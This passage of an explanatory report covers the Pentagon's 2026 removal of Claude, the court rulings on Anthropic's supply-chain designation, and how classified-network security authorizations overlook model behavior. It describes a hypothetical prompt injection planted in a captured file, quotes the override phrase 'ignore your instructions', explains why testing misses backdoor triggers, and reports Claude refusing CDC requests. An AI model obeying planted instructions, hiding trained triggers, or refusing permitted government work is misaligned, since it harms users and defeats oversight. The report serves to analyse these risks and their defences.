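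Smaller developers without such agreements can pay a company such as Palantir, which offers FedStart, or Second Front to get them onto secure networks. Second Front's chief executive, Tyler Sweatt, described a "massive increase in demand" after the department labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026). Sweatt was describing his own company's sales prospects, but Stone also found that startups such as Smack Technologies, which had 19 employees, were getting more calls from the military.

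### GenAI.mil

The department launched GenAI.mil, its portal for unclassified work, in December 2025 for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors, with Google's Gemini as the first model. It had planned to add Claude, but the dispute with Anthropic prevented that. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok joined on August 31, 2026. All three products are cleared for Level 5, so they can handle sensitive unclassified data but not classified data.

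In its May announcement about classified networks, the department cited GenAI.mil as proof of progress. More than 1.3 million people had used the portal in five months, sending tens of millions of prompts and deploying hundreds of thousands of agents. Warren objected that these figures measure only how much people use AI. They also come from a different network, so they don't show how well any model performs on secret material.

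The number of agents is hard to interpret. The official who compared GenAI.mil with a paid Claude account told Vincent four months later that users couldn't build agents on GenAI.mil. Perhaps the department counts any saved set of instructions as an agent, while the official meant a program that can act in other systems such as email. Some users may also have had features that others lacked.

Users may miss these differences when the product name is the same. An officer may use ChatGPT both on GenAI.mil and in Maven on the secret network. The two are separate installations, possibly with different versions, instructions and safeguards, so a good experience with one is limited evidence about the other.

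### The models in Palantir's military software

According to Stan, the most recent list is the one Sankar gave CBS on October 11, 2026, which covers models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and open-weight models such as Nemotron. Sankar did not mention Llama, though it could be among the open-weight models, and the published account gives no version numbers.

In September, Michael told reporters that Maven had moved off Claude months earlier, according to Vincent. He said its users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster than either. Michael led the department's side of the dispute with Anthropic and offered no measurements, so his comparison is weak evidence of the models' quality, but it is better evidence that Maven was using both ChatGPT and Grok.

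Neither Michael nor Sankar explained which arrangement had brought ChatGPT into Maven. Palantir could be calling it through Microsoft's service, under the two companies' 2024 agreement, or using an installation that OpenAI set up under its own 2026 contract. The arrangement affects oversight, because OpenAI promised to run its own classifiers under the 2026 contract, and Microsoft's earlier service may not have them.

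On October 26, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that it was still unclear whether the department had found an adequate replacement for Claude. The reports of difficulty they cite include two from March, before Maven's transition, so this evidence does little to contradict Sankar's account that Claude had been replaced. Whether the new models are as good is a separate question. In July, Warren asked the department how it compares the accuracy of different companies' models for a given task, and an answer would be more useful for judging their quality than the impressions of an official or a vendor.

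### Whether Anthropic was first

Anthropic describes itself as the first frontier AI company on the government's classified networks. Toh and Mullins repeat the claim, but their source is Anthropic's own statement. Microsoft's record is a better way to check it.

| Date | OpenAI's models | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | GPT-4 goes live on Microsoft's top secret cloud, before accreditation | |
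| June 2024 | | Anthropic offers two Claude 3 models in Amazon's marketplace for intelligence agencies |
| November 2024 | | Claude is available in Palantir's accredited secret environment |
| Early 2025 | Microsoft's service receives top secret authorization | |
| February 2025 | Microsoft's service receives Level 6 authorization | |
| February 2026 | OpenAI makes its own agreement for classified use | Axios reports that Claude is the only model in the military's classified systems |

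GPT-4 was running on a classified cloud about a month before the earliest date Anthropic gives for its own classified work. Anthropic's claim to have been first is therefore wrong if "first" means that a leading developer's model was answering questions there.

The claim is much stronger for authorized use on the military's secret network. Claude was available there about three months before Microsoft's service had permission to handle secret data. Anthropic was also ahead of OpenAI itself, which acknowledges that it held back from classified contracts and left the early work to Microsoft. A host on WBUR (2026) said Anthropic led because military officials considered Claude the most advanced and secure model, and both explanations could be true.

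The report that Claude was still the only model in February 2026 is harder to reconcile with Microsoft's approvals, which were a year old by then. However, an authorized service may have few users, and other evidence suggests that the OpenAI models were little used in the main military systems. Michael told Vincent that the department had been "solely reliant on one model". In March 2026 Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said that the company's products were integrated with Anthropic and would "probably" be integrated with other models in future, according to Bloomberg Law's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026). He would be unlikely to say this if GPT-4 had already been widely used through Palantir's classified software. Intelligence agencies may still have used Microsoft's top secret service without publicizing it.

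### How the arrangements compare

The entries marked "probably" are inferences from how the companies divide the work.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who hosts the model | Whose authorization applies | What the developer can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude through Palantir, from November 2024 | Anthropic, with a copy in Palantir's secret environment | Amazon's machines, under Palantir's platform | Palantir's and Amazon's, at Level 6 | No prompts or risk scores |
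| Open models such as Llama and Nemotron | Anyone who downloads them; an agency can keep its own retrained version | A contractor, a cloud company or the agency | The host's | Nothing, unless a user reports it |
| OpenAI's models through Microsoft, authorized for secret data from February 2025 | OpenAI and Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft's, at Level 6 and for top secret | Probably nothing directly |
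| OpenAI's own agreement, February 2026 | OpenAI and probably its cloud host | A cloud that OpenAI has not named | Unpublished | Enough to check its limits on use, according to OpenAI |
| Google's amended contract, April 2026 | Probably Google, with a copy on the classified network | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| xAI's agreement, February 2026 | Probably xAI, with a copy on the classified network | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |

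## Contract limits on use and the removal of Claude in 2026

The Defense Department removed Claude after a contract dispute. Anthropic wanted to keep two prohibitions on military use, and the department wanted the right to use the model for any lawful purpose. The department had used Claude since 2024 and did not identify Anthropic as a possible supply chain risk until March 2026, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

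### How a usage policy reaches a military user

Anthropic contracts with suppliers such as Palantir, not with the analysts who use Claude in Maven. The supplier accepts Anthropic's usage policy in order to offer the model. Palantir, as the prime contractor, has a separate contract with the department, and presumably has to repeat Anthropic's restrictions there to bind the analysts. The companies have not published the wording.

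If a military command broke one of the restrictions, Anthropic's legal claim would probably be against Palantir. Anthropic could complain, sue or refuse to supply newer models, but the copy on the classified network would keep running. Anthropic would also have to learn of the breach from someone else, because it can't see the prompts.

Anthropic's terms for military work were looser than its public ones. By January 2026 they permitted offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. From the start, they had prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the policy "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic could not enforce by technical means.

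Anthropic's lack of access is one reason for this, but access alone would not solve the problem. A request to list the vehicles in a drone image looks the same whether an analyst will read the answer or a program will pass it to a weapon. A request to summarize one American's records could be part of an ordinary investigation or one of a million similar requests. The model receives a prompt but no information about what other software does with the output.

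Anthropic can train Claude to refuse some requests that are dangerous whoever makes them. In its September ruling, the federal appeals court in Washington noted that Anthropic has stopped Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Anthropic also trains the model on a "constitution", a written set of principles about matters such as privacy and avoiding harm. This training affects what Claude will produce, separately from the contract's limits on what customers may do with it. Much of the later argument in court was about whether a company that insists on contract limits might start to enforce them through training.

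### How the dispute developed

In fall 2025 the department and Anthropic began to discuss adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. That objection might no longer apply as models improve. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Software could combine millions of lawfully obtained records into profiles that agencies previously lacked the staff to compile, and a contract that allowed every lawful use would allow this too.

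The department answered that the law already limits the military, and that officials who answer to the president and Congress should decide how to fight within those limits. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

Neither prohibition has an obvious boundary. At Shyam Sankar's figure for Palantir's software, 1,000 strikes planned by one person in four hours, that person would have about 14 seconds to check each strike. The planning might not count as autonomous, because a human would still approve every strike, but the human would contribute very little. Anthropic's terms would have required somebody to decide whether such a case was prohibited, and the department's terms would leave the decision to its own lawyers.

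An Anthropic executive made the department more suspicious by questioning a software vendor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports that Anthropic gave the court identified the vendor as Palantir and the operation as the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an unsigned account that quotes the appeals court at length.

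The government's records do not show whether the executive in this conversation was asking about Claude's reliability, the legality of the operation or something else. Emil Michael, who led the negotiations for the department, did not identify any step Anthropic took to stop the use of Claude. Before the department acted against Anthropic, Amodei told it that the company had no objection. But a military customer could reasonably worry when a supplier asks about an operation, even if the supplier does nothing more.

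On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk. He might instead obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply what national defense needs.

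Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for the Defense Department and others. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. On March 3 he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. Michael nevertheless emailed Amodei new contract language on March 4 and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

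### The department's case against Anthropic

Michael set out the department's reasons in a four-page memo dated March 2, arguing that Anthropic was trying to give itself an "operational veto" by adding restrictions beyond those in law. According to his later account, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on December 4, 2025, that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. Anthropic appears to have meant the exception as a concession, but it would have been of little use to a commander under attack, who couldn't wait for the company to answer the phone.

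Michael also warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. The department dropped that argument once it became clear that Anthropic could not reach an installed model. Its stronger argument was that the company might tamper with the next version before delivering it, and this does not depend on remote access. It runs as follows:

1. Anthropic deliberately shapes Claude's values and refusals through training.
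2. Nobody can read a model's weights and list everything it will do.
3. Tests cover only a sample of situations, so a harmful change could go unnoticed until an unusual one arises.
4. The department has to keep installing new versions, or its AI will fall behind.
5. Anthropic objects to some lawful military uses and might object to more.

The department concluded that it would have to trust Anthropic each time it installed a new version, and that it could no longer do so. Its lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the court of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Lawfare described a related fear that undisclosed guardrails reflecting the company's own morality could endanger troops and civilians.

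The third step is a serious technical concern because a developer can train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase or situation appears, and a tester who never tries that trigger will probably miss the change. Under the same argument, the department could call Anthropic a risk and still use Claude for another six months, because the installed version had passed its tests and Anthropic could not alter it.

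The weakness is that the first four steps apply to any company that supplies a proprietary model. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. Only the fifth step singles out Anthropic, and the main evidence for it was that the company had openly refused a contract term and publicly criticized the department. A company planning secret sabotage would have had good reason to accept the term and avoid attention. The government had no evidence that Anthropic had ever tried to interfere with an operation or planned to.

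The department did not need to prove any such plan to stop buying Claude, and Anthropic repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. A designation also keeps a company out of other contractors' work for the department. Government lawyers argued that ordinary procurement powers would not deal adequately with Anthropic as a subcontractor.

### Why two courts reached different results

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts because Congress gave the appeals court in Washington sole power to review designations under the 2018 law. It challenged the other designation in California, in a case that also covered the orders Trump and Hegseth had announced on social media.

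| | District court in California, August 27, 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, September 25, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Also data extraction and other ways to "manipulate" a product |
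| Hostile intent | Necessary | Unnecessary |
| Advance notice | The department had to give it | Notice and a chance to respond afterwards were enough |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for criticism | The department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | For Anthropic on nearly every claim | For the department, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the law targeted covert acts such as hidden malicious code, and that stubborn bargaining in the open does not make a company an adversary. She also found serious faults in the procedure. The law required Hegseth to consider less drastic measures, but the records contained only a standard sentence saying none were available. Department rules called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, did it instead and finished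 one business day after Hegseth had announced the result.

Other government actions made Lin doubt that the fear of sabotage was genuine. Hegseth had considered using the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, a new model with uses in cybersecurity, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to deploy it. The government also conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for barring contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

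In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 law is broader. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, reports that they read "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. On this reading, a company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks is manipulating it to deny a function, however good its reasons. Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

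The majority accepted the argument about updates. Anthropic pointed out that it had no "kill switch", but the majority replied that the department could not rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". It also held that Hegseth could make a clean break instead of examining each contractor's use of Claude.

The majority's factual examples are weaker than its reading of the law. The judges wrote that restrictions in Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, but the best-documented case, the CDC's, involved a commercial model rather than Claude Gov. The judges also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation, but Michael had described the use that Anthropic questioned as "clearly permitted" under those terms in his own memo.

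Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that Congress meant intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. Bot Mutiny quotes her as writing that the law was not meant to cover "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

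Both sides have a reasonable argument from the text. Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 instead of the older law's "adversary", which supports the majority on who can pose a risk but is less helpful in determining what that person has to do. If "deny" means only to decline to allow something, an ordinary software license that limits customers' use of a product could make its seller a supply chain risk. Henderson's reading avoids that result, but it gives the department less protection against a supplier that openly builds its own policy into a product the military needs.

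The two courts agreed more than their results suggest. The appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in the older law. The courts disagreed mainly on two constitutional questions, whether the government was punishing Anthropic's speech and whether it owed the company advance notice. Neither court decided whether Claude was reliable enough for the uses Anthropic prohibited.

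### The appeals

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Those reversals show that the court is willing to overturn such rulings, but estimating how likely it is to do so also requires knowing how often it let them stand.

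The government had appealed Lin's preliminary injunction of March 26, which suspended the measures in the California case, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force, so the department and contractors working for it can't use Claude in covered systems. Lin's ruling, however, removes the basis for the ban at civilian agencies and for Hegseth's wider boycott.

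### Removing Claude from working systems

On March 5, 2026, the department's chief information officer ordered its organizations to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days. (The appeals court dated the order March 6.) The order also applied to defense contractors, and the department was to write the prohibition into current and future contracts.

Some civilian agencies removed Claude within hours or days. The Office of Personnel Management announced on February 27 that it had blocked Claude, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models within about a week. Government lawyers described these steps as choices among optional AI models. When employees use a chatbot in a separate window, an administrator can block it and the employees can open another one. The military, by contrast, had built Claude into procedures that other software and people relied on.

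Contractors first had to find every use of Claude. Some of their products sent requests to it, and others contained work it had helped produce. Several trade associations told the California court that their members had no clear guidance on products containing "Anthropic-assisted work product". A company can easily disconnect a model from its software, but it is much harder to identify all the code that programmers wrote with the model's help, and it is not obvious that removing that code would make anyone safer.

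Replacement models then needed approval. The department and cloud providers test each new Claude model with prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with earlier results and with human responses. Another company's model would need at least as much testing, because testers can learn little about it from Claude's results.

Staff also had to adapt the workflows. A team might, for example, have used Claude to extract coordinates from incoming reports and send them to a map, adjusting the instructions by trial and error until the answers arrived in the right format. Given the same instructions, a new model might reverse latitude and longitude, add a sentence of explanation or guess a location when the report gives none. Somebody would probably notice the error caused by an extra sentence at once, but a guessed location would look like any other point on the map.

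The team therefore has to run the new model on old reports whose correct answers are known. If a command has 200 such workflows and the new model handles 95% of them without changes, only 10 need rewriting, but staff must test all 200 to find those 10. Agents need more care, because a new model may choose different tools or take the same steps in a different order. Models also differ in what they refuse, so a replacement not adapted to classified material might refuse a task that Claude Gov accepted.

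The 180 days ended on September 1. On September 10 Michael told reporters that the department had moved about 90% of its classified work and would finish by the end of the month, Vincent reported. Michael did not explain what the 90% measured. If it refers to systems or tasks, the remaining 10% could include the hardest ones.

The lawsuits don't fully explain the delay. Lin's injunction in March left the department free to change suppliers, and on April 8 the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. Michael gave no cost for the work.

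Accounts of how the change went in Maven conflict.

| Source | Date described | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Two people who spoke to Reuters | March 2026 | Many of Maven's prompts and workflows depended on Claude |
| Emil Michael | September 10, 2026 | All the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" |
| The BBC's sources | Around the end of September 2026 | Claude was still in Maven |
| The Defense Department | October 2026 | It had stopped using Anthropic's products |
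| Palantir | October 2026 | The change had no effect on operations |

Michael and the BBC's sources can't both be right if they meant the same thing. Michael may have been describing only the main workflows, while some people still used Claude for smaller tasks. The model could also have remained installed and available after most users had switched. Michael had a reason to present the transition as quick and easy, and the BBC's sources may have known about only one part of the system. Usage logs would settle the matter, but they are on classified networks.

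Palantir's statement could be true even if the change took a great deal of work behind the scenes. If the company kept Claude running until each replacement was ready, commanders may have noticed little while engineers rebuilt hundreds of prompts. Errors such as the guessed location might not count as an operational effect because nobody had discovered them. Palantir also had a commercial reason to play down any trouble, since it sells software that is supposed to let customers change models easily.

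There are few public complaints from users, and they are easy to misread. The official's complaint that Vincent reported was about GenAI.mil, which never offered Claude. Most reports of difficulty in Maven date from March, before the department had finished replacing the model.

### What other developers agreed to

Hegseth told Anthropic that the department's other vendors had never raised the same concerns. Those vendors' published terms are incomplete, but they suggest that the vendors accepted the "lawful use" standard in different ways.

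| Developer | Permitted uses | Other known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the removal | Uses allowed by its policy for military customers | No mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare; no technical means of enforcement |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes, with some stated limits | Models stay in the cloud; OpenAI runs its own safeguards; the department's intelligence agencies need a separate agreement |
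| Google | "Any lawful government purpose", according to press reports | Google helps to adjust safety settings when the government asks |
| xAI | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| The eight companies announced in May 2026 | "Lawful operational use" | Mostly unpublished |

OpenAI gave up the kind of contractual veto that Anthropic wanted but kept more technical control. In an internal memo that The Information published, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He was writing about a rival on the day it won the agreement, so his judgment deserves somewhat less weight.

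OpenAI's continuing control is hard to reconcile with the department's stated fear that a supplier might interfere. A company that runs live safeguards could, depending on how they work, disrupt an operation more easily than one that delivers fixed weights and has no further role. The department may have judged that OpenAI had less reason to interfere because it had accepted the lawful-use standard. But the majority in Washington held that a supplier's motives don't matter under the 2018 law, so the same reasoning could also apply to OpenAI's classifiers.

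A "lawful use" clause also protects against Anthropic's two concerns differently. The Constitution and statutes that the department can't change by itself limit surveillance of Americans, although they leave the gaps that worried Amodei. Limits on autonomous weapons depend more on the department's own policy. A 2023 directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a defense secretary could have it rewritten without asking Congress or any AI developer.

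## What a security authorization examines and what it leaves out about a model's behavior

The security authorization that lets a model run on a classified network is mainly about protecting data, and officials can grant it without deciding whether the model's answers are good enough for any particular task. Anthropic's contract terms separately limited what the military could use Claude for.

### What an Impact Level 6 authorization asserts

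A DISA official who authorizes a cloud service at Impact Level 6 states only that the service, as its security plan describes it, meets the requirements for holding data up to secret, apart from a list of known weaknesses, and that the official accepts the remaining risk until the authorization expires.

The requirements serve three aims, which federal law defines in 44 U.S.C. § 3552. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read the data. Integrity means that the data is protected from improper modification or destruction. Availability means that authorized users can get the data when they need it. If the environment holds a secret report on a foreign port, for example, the authorization gives a command good reason to believe that outsiders can't read the report, an intruder can't rewrite it undetected, and a failed disk won't destroy it.

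A security authorization examines whether information stays secret, unaltered and available. A language model can give an analyst a false account of a report without affecting any of these protections. Assessors check whether someone has tampered with stored or transmitted data. An invented sentence in a summary involves no such tampering, though a lawyer could try to stretch "improper modification" to cover it.

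### How officials treat a model inside an authorized system

The *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025) divides an AI system into the model and an "infrastructure layer" of computers, storage, networks and services around it. The infrastructure layer needs an authority to operate, but the model does not.

The model goes through a lighter process called Assess Only, which the department uses for components that run inside a larger system. A team gathers evidence about the model, such as its source, training background, software components, and the results of scans and tests. The team adds this evidence to the infrastructure's file, and the authorizing official makes one decision covering both the infrastructure and the model.

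Adding a model to an approved system typically doesn't require a new authorization, though the authorizing official can demand one and should if the risk has changed. This fits how Claude was added to an environment that DISA had accredited two years earlier.

An authorization therefore involves some review of a model's behavior. The file should include test results, and the department wants teams to confirm that a model performs "within accepted parameters". But the department does not hold authorizing officials answerable for how well a model performs, and asks them only to consider the test results when they weigh the risk. For example, an official who reads that a model answered 80% of test questions correctly would find nothing in the guide about whether 80% is enough.

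The department first issued the guide in July 2024, four months before Palantir made Claude available at the secret level. The second version, issued in July 2025, added the lists of controls to consider for the model itself. The officials who let Claude onto the secret network in 2024 therefore had less guidance, and the department has not published what they checked.

### The controls that come closest to behavior

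Control SI-10 in the federal catalogue requires a system to check its inputs. A form can reject an invalid date because a programmer knows in advance what a date looks like. A prompt can be almost any text, so software can check its length and characters but has no comparable rule for deciding whether the content is valid. An enhancement, SI-10(3), calls for predictable behavior when an input is invalid. An assessor can confirm that Palantir's AIP rejects an oversized file, but this tests the application and doesn't measure Claude's behavior.

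SI-15, the control on output filtering, is the closest to a check on a model's answers. It requires a system to compare a program's output with the expected content, mainly to detect signs of an attack, such as a web page that suddenly displays a table of passwords. FedRAMP's High baseline omits this control, but the Defense Department recommends considering it for AI models. A filter could easily reject coordinates with an impossible latitude, such as 140 degrees. Checking a summary requires comparing it with its sources, which usually takes a person or another language model that also makes mistakes.

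SI-7 covers software integrity. A tool computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, from the file of weights. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so the tool can detect tampering between the developer's office and the classified server. It can't detect a fault that was already in the weights when the developer computed the first hash.

The supply chain controls cover where a component came from and who handled it. SR-4, for example, requires a record of a component's origin. For a model, this record should include the sources of the training data, but developers of proprietary models seldom disclose all of them. Even from a complete record, a buyer could not reliably predict how the model would answer a given question.

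CM-3 requires someone to approve and document each change to a system, and CM-4 requires someone to analyze the change's effects on security and privacy beforehand. Both apply when a command installs a new model. They apply when a Palantir engineer rewrites AIP's standing instructions only if the command treats those instructions as part of the system's configuration.

AU-2 requires organizations to decide which events the system logs. They may log only that a user sent a request at 9:14, or keep the full prompt and answer. The Defense Department's AI priority lists include event logging for development, but not for deployment or monitoring. The ordinary baseline still requires logs, but a team that worked only from the AI lists could easily overlook the need to record prompts and answers.

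Incident response starts when somebody reports an incident. Federal law defines an incident as an event that, without lawful authority, endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system, or that violates security policies or the law. A wrong answer given to an authorized user by an authorized model usually doesn't meet this definition, so the user may have no reason to report it to the security team.

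### Six failures and the controls that apply

The table matches these controls and a few others to six ways a model can fail. The department publishes no such mapping, so the entries are inferences from what the controls require.

| Failure | What would catch it | What would only record it | What would miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | Nothing reliable; output filtering (SI-15) in narrow cases, such as impossible coordinates | Event logs (AU-2), if they include answers | Input checks (SI-10) and integrity checks (SI-7) |
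| Unwanted refusals | Nothing | Event logs, if they include answers | System monitoring (SI-4), because the service is running normally |
| Biased or escalatory advice | Nothing | Event logs, if they include answers | Output filtering and incident response (IR-4) |
| Obeying instructions hidden in a document | Input checks, for known phrases only | Event logs, especially of the commands an agent runs | Integrity checks, because the weights are unchanged |
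| Concealed behavior planted in training | Integrity checks, only if someone altered the weights after the developer took a fingerprint | Records of origin (SR-4), and event logs once the behavior appears | Vulnerability scans (RA-5) |
| Changed behavior after a new version | Impact analysis (CM-4), if it includes tests of the answers | Change records (CM-3) | Integrity checks, because the new file is the approved one |

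Bias and escalation are hard to catch because a single answer may look reasonable. Suppose a planner asks for options after a ship enters disputed waters, and the model recommends a show of force. An experienced officer might have done the same. The problem would appear only if someone compared hundreds of answers and found that the model recommended force much more often than experts did. Someone could use logs to make this comparison, but no control requires it.

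Hidden instructions are a security problem in the ordinary sense, because an adversary causes the failure. The model receives the user's question and the attached documents as one stream of text, and may follow a command in a document. An enemy unit could leave a laptop where US troops will find it, with a file containing a hidden instruction for any AI to omit a certain brigade. Analysts read captured documents as part of their work, so they would bring the file onto the secret network themselves. The enemy's text would then get in even though the network's isolation keeps the enemy from connecting to the model.

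An input check can search for phrases such as "ignore your instructions", but an attacker can rephrase them. Limits on access are more dependable because they reduce the harm even when nobody detects the attack. Control AC-6, least privilege, limits each user and program to the permissions it needs. If the model can only write a summary, a hidden command produces a bad summary, but the same command can do far more damage if the model can also edit a shared map or send messages.

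The department's argument that Anthropic might tamper with a future version of Claude centered on concealed behavior planted in training. In its guide, the department covers the related case of an attacker who plants a hidden trigger by altering the training data, and it advises organizations to secure and monitor the training environment. That advice is sensible for a model the department trains itself, but Anthropic trained Claude on its own systems, and the department could only inspect the result.

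Testing is a poor way to find such a trigger. If the trigger appears in a fraction *p* of realistic prompts, then *n* randomly chosen tests will include it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If a trigger appears in one prompt in a million, 10,000 test prompts have about a 1% chance of including it, and a tester would need about three million for a 95% chance. An attacker can choose a much rarer phrase. Testers who search deliberately for suspicious behavior may have better odds, but they can't prove that no trigger exists.

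Existing procedures cover a change in behavior after an update better than they cover other failures. The command learns through change control that a new version is coming, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the department and cloud providers evaluate each new Claude model before the department approves it. How much they catch depends on the prompts they choose. A test set of radar questions will probably not reveal that the new version has become worse at translating Persian.

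### A summary that loses its caveat

Suppose the report on the foreign port contains these two sentences: "A single source of unknown reliability states that two missile launchers arrived on Monday. Satellite images from Tuesday do not confirm this." An analyst asks the model to summarize the week's reports, and it writes, "Two missile launchers arrived at the port on Monday."

Every security control can pass even when a model's summary omits a caveat from a report. The analyst logs in with a valid hardware token and has permission to open the report. The prompt is well formed and sent over an encrypted connection. The model's weights match their fingerprint. The summary carries the correct classification label and goes only to someone cleared to read it. The system logs the request, and nothing triggers an alarm. The report is unchanged, so anyone who opens it will still find the caveat.

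The analyst's supervisor may never open the report. If a summary omits a caveat and the supervisor's staff use the model to combine it with nine others into a briefing, even a perfect model could not restore the caveat, because it isn't in the prompt. If a caveat has a 95% chance of surviving each round of summarizing, it has about an 86% chance of surviving three. A command that produces 200 briefings this way, each with one important caveat, would lose about 28 of those caveats.

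Conventional software can make a similar mistake, for example by cutting each entry off after 80 characters and so removing the second sentence. But it would do this every time, and a programmer could find and fix the line of code responsible under SI-2, the control on fixing flaws. The model may keep the caveat in one summary and drop it in the next, and there is no faulty line of code to correct.

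The summary violates Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets US standards for analytic writing rather than security and requires analysts to explain the uncertainty in their judgments. A supervisor who enforces the directive might catch the error by asking how many sources support the claim. Palantir could help by linking each sentence of a summary to its source passage. A command could also test the model on old reports and count how often its summaries omit caveats. A Level 6 authorization does not require any of these steps.

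### The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention

The clearest documented case in this dispute of a model failing a government user came in 2025, when commercial Claude refused requests from the CDC. During the later contract negotiations, Anthropic said in an email to the Defense Department that the problem was "almost resolved".

Monitoring software counts a refusal as a success because the server received a valid request and promptly returned a well-formed answer over an encrypted connection. A dashboard could show 100% availability for a month in which an epidemiologist got no useful answers from the service. The court did not say which cloud service the CDC used or what authorization it had, but no authorization described so far would have required anyone to check in advance whether the model would answer the agency's questions.

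The problem was probably that a model trained for the general public was poorly suited to the agency's specialized work. A day of trials with typical questions would probably have revealed this. An agency can test a model's fitness for its work even if its security officials do not ask for such a test.

An agency can't judge a model simply by counting refusals. In 2025, a contributor to Defense One (2026) gave several leading models more than 80 questions from two tests of political ideology. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the most neutral, largely because it declined to give opinions. An executive order on federal purchases of AI requires models without built-in "ideological biases", so the government may want a model to decline questions about party politics but answer questions about a virus.

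The federal appeals court in Washington counted Claude's refusals of government requests as evidence of a supply chain risk, though they would have counted as normal service under the ordinary security controls. The two results don't conflict, because the court applied a broad supply chain statute rather than the control catalogue, but they leave agencies without a consistent answer to whether an unhelpful model is a security problem.

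### Attempts to extend the rules to AI

Several federal efforts since 2024 have added AI to the security rules, but most cover a model's behavior only when an attacker causes it.

| Measure | Does it cover behavior? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NIST overlay for predictive AI | Partly, when someone changes the system | Outline published January 2026 |
| NIST overlay for language models | Unknown | No draft listed in October 2026 |
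| Defense Department guide on AI cyber risk | As evidence for the official, with no standard to meet | Second version issued July 2025 |
| Defense act for 2026, section 1512 | Only behavior that an attacker causes | Law |
| Defense act for 2026, section 1513 | No, apart from protection against tampering | Law |
| Defense act for 2026, section 1533 | Yes | Law; framework due June 2027 |
| House proposals for the 2027 act | Partly, through incident reports and testing | Not yet law in October 2026 |

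A NIST overlay adapts the general catalogue of controls to one kind of system. In its outline for predictive AI, NIST (2026) uses the examples of software that forecasts equipment failures and software that screens job applicants. It warns that minor configuration changes could make such a model biased or less accurate, and it expands the impact analysis in CM-4 to include "model behavior". It also expects organizations not to deploy a model that fails their own quality metrics. This comes closer to judging whether a model is fit for use than anything in FedRAMP's baselines, although the metrics NIST suggests measure resistance to known attacks.

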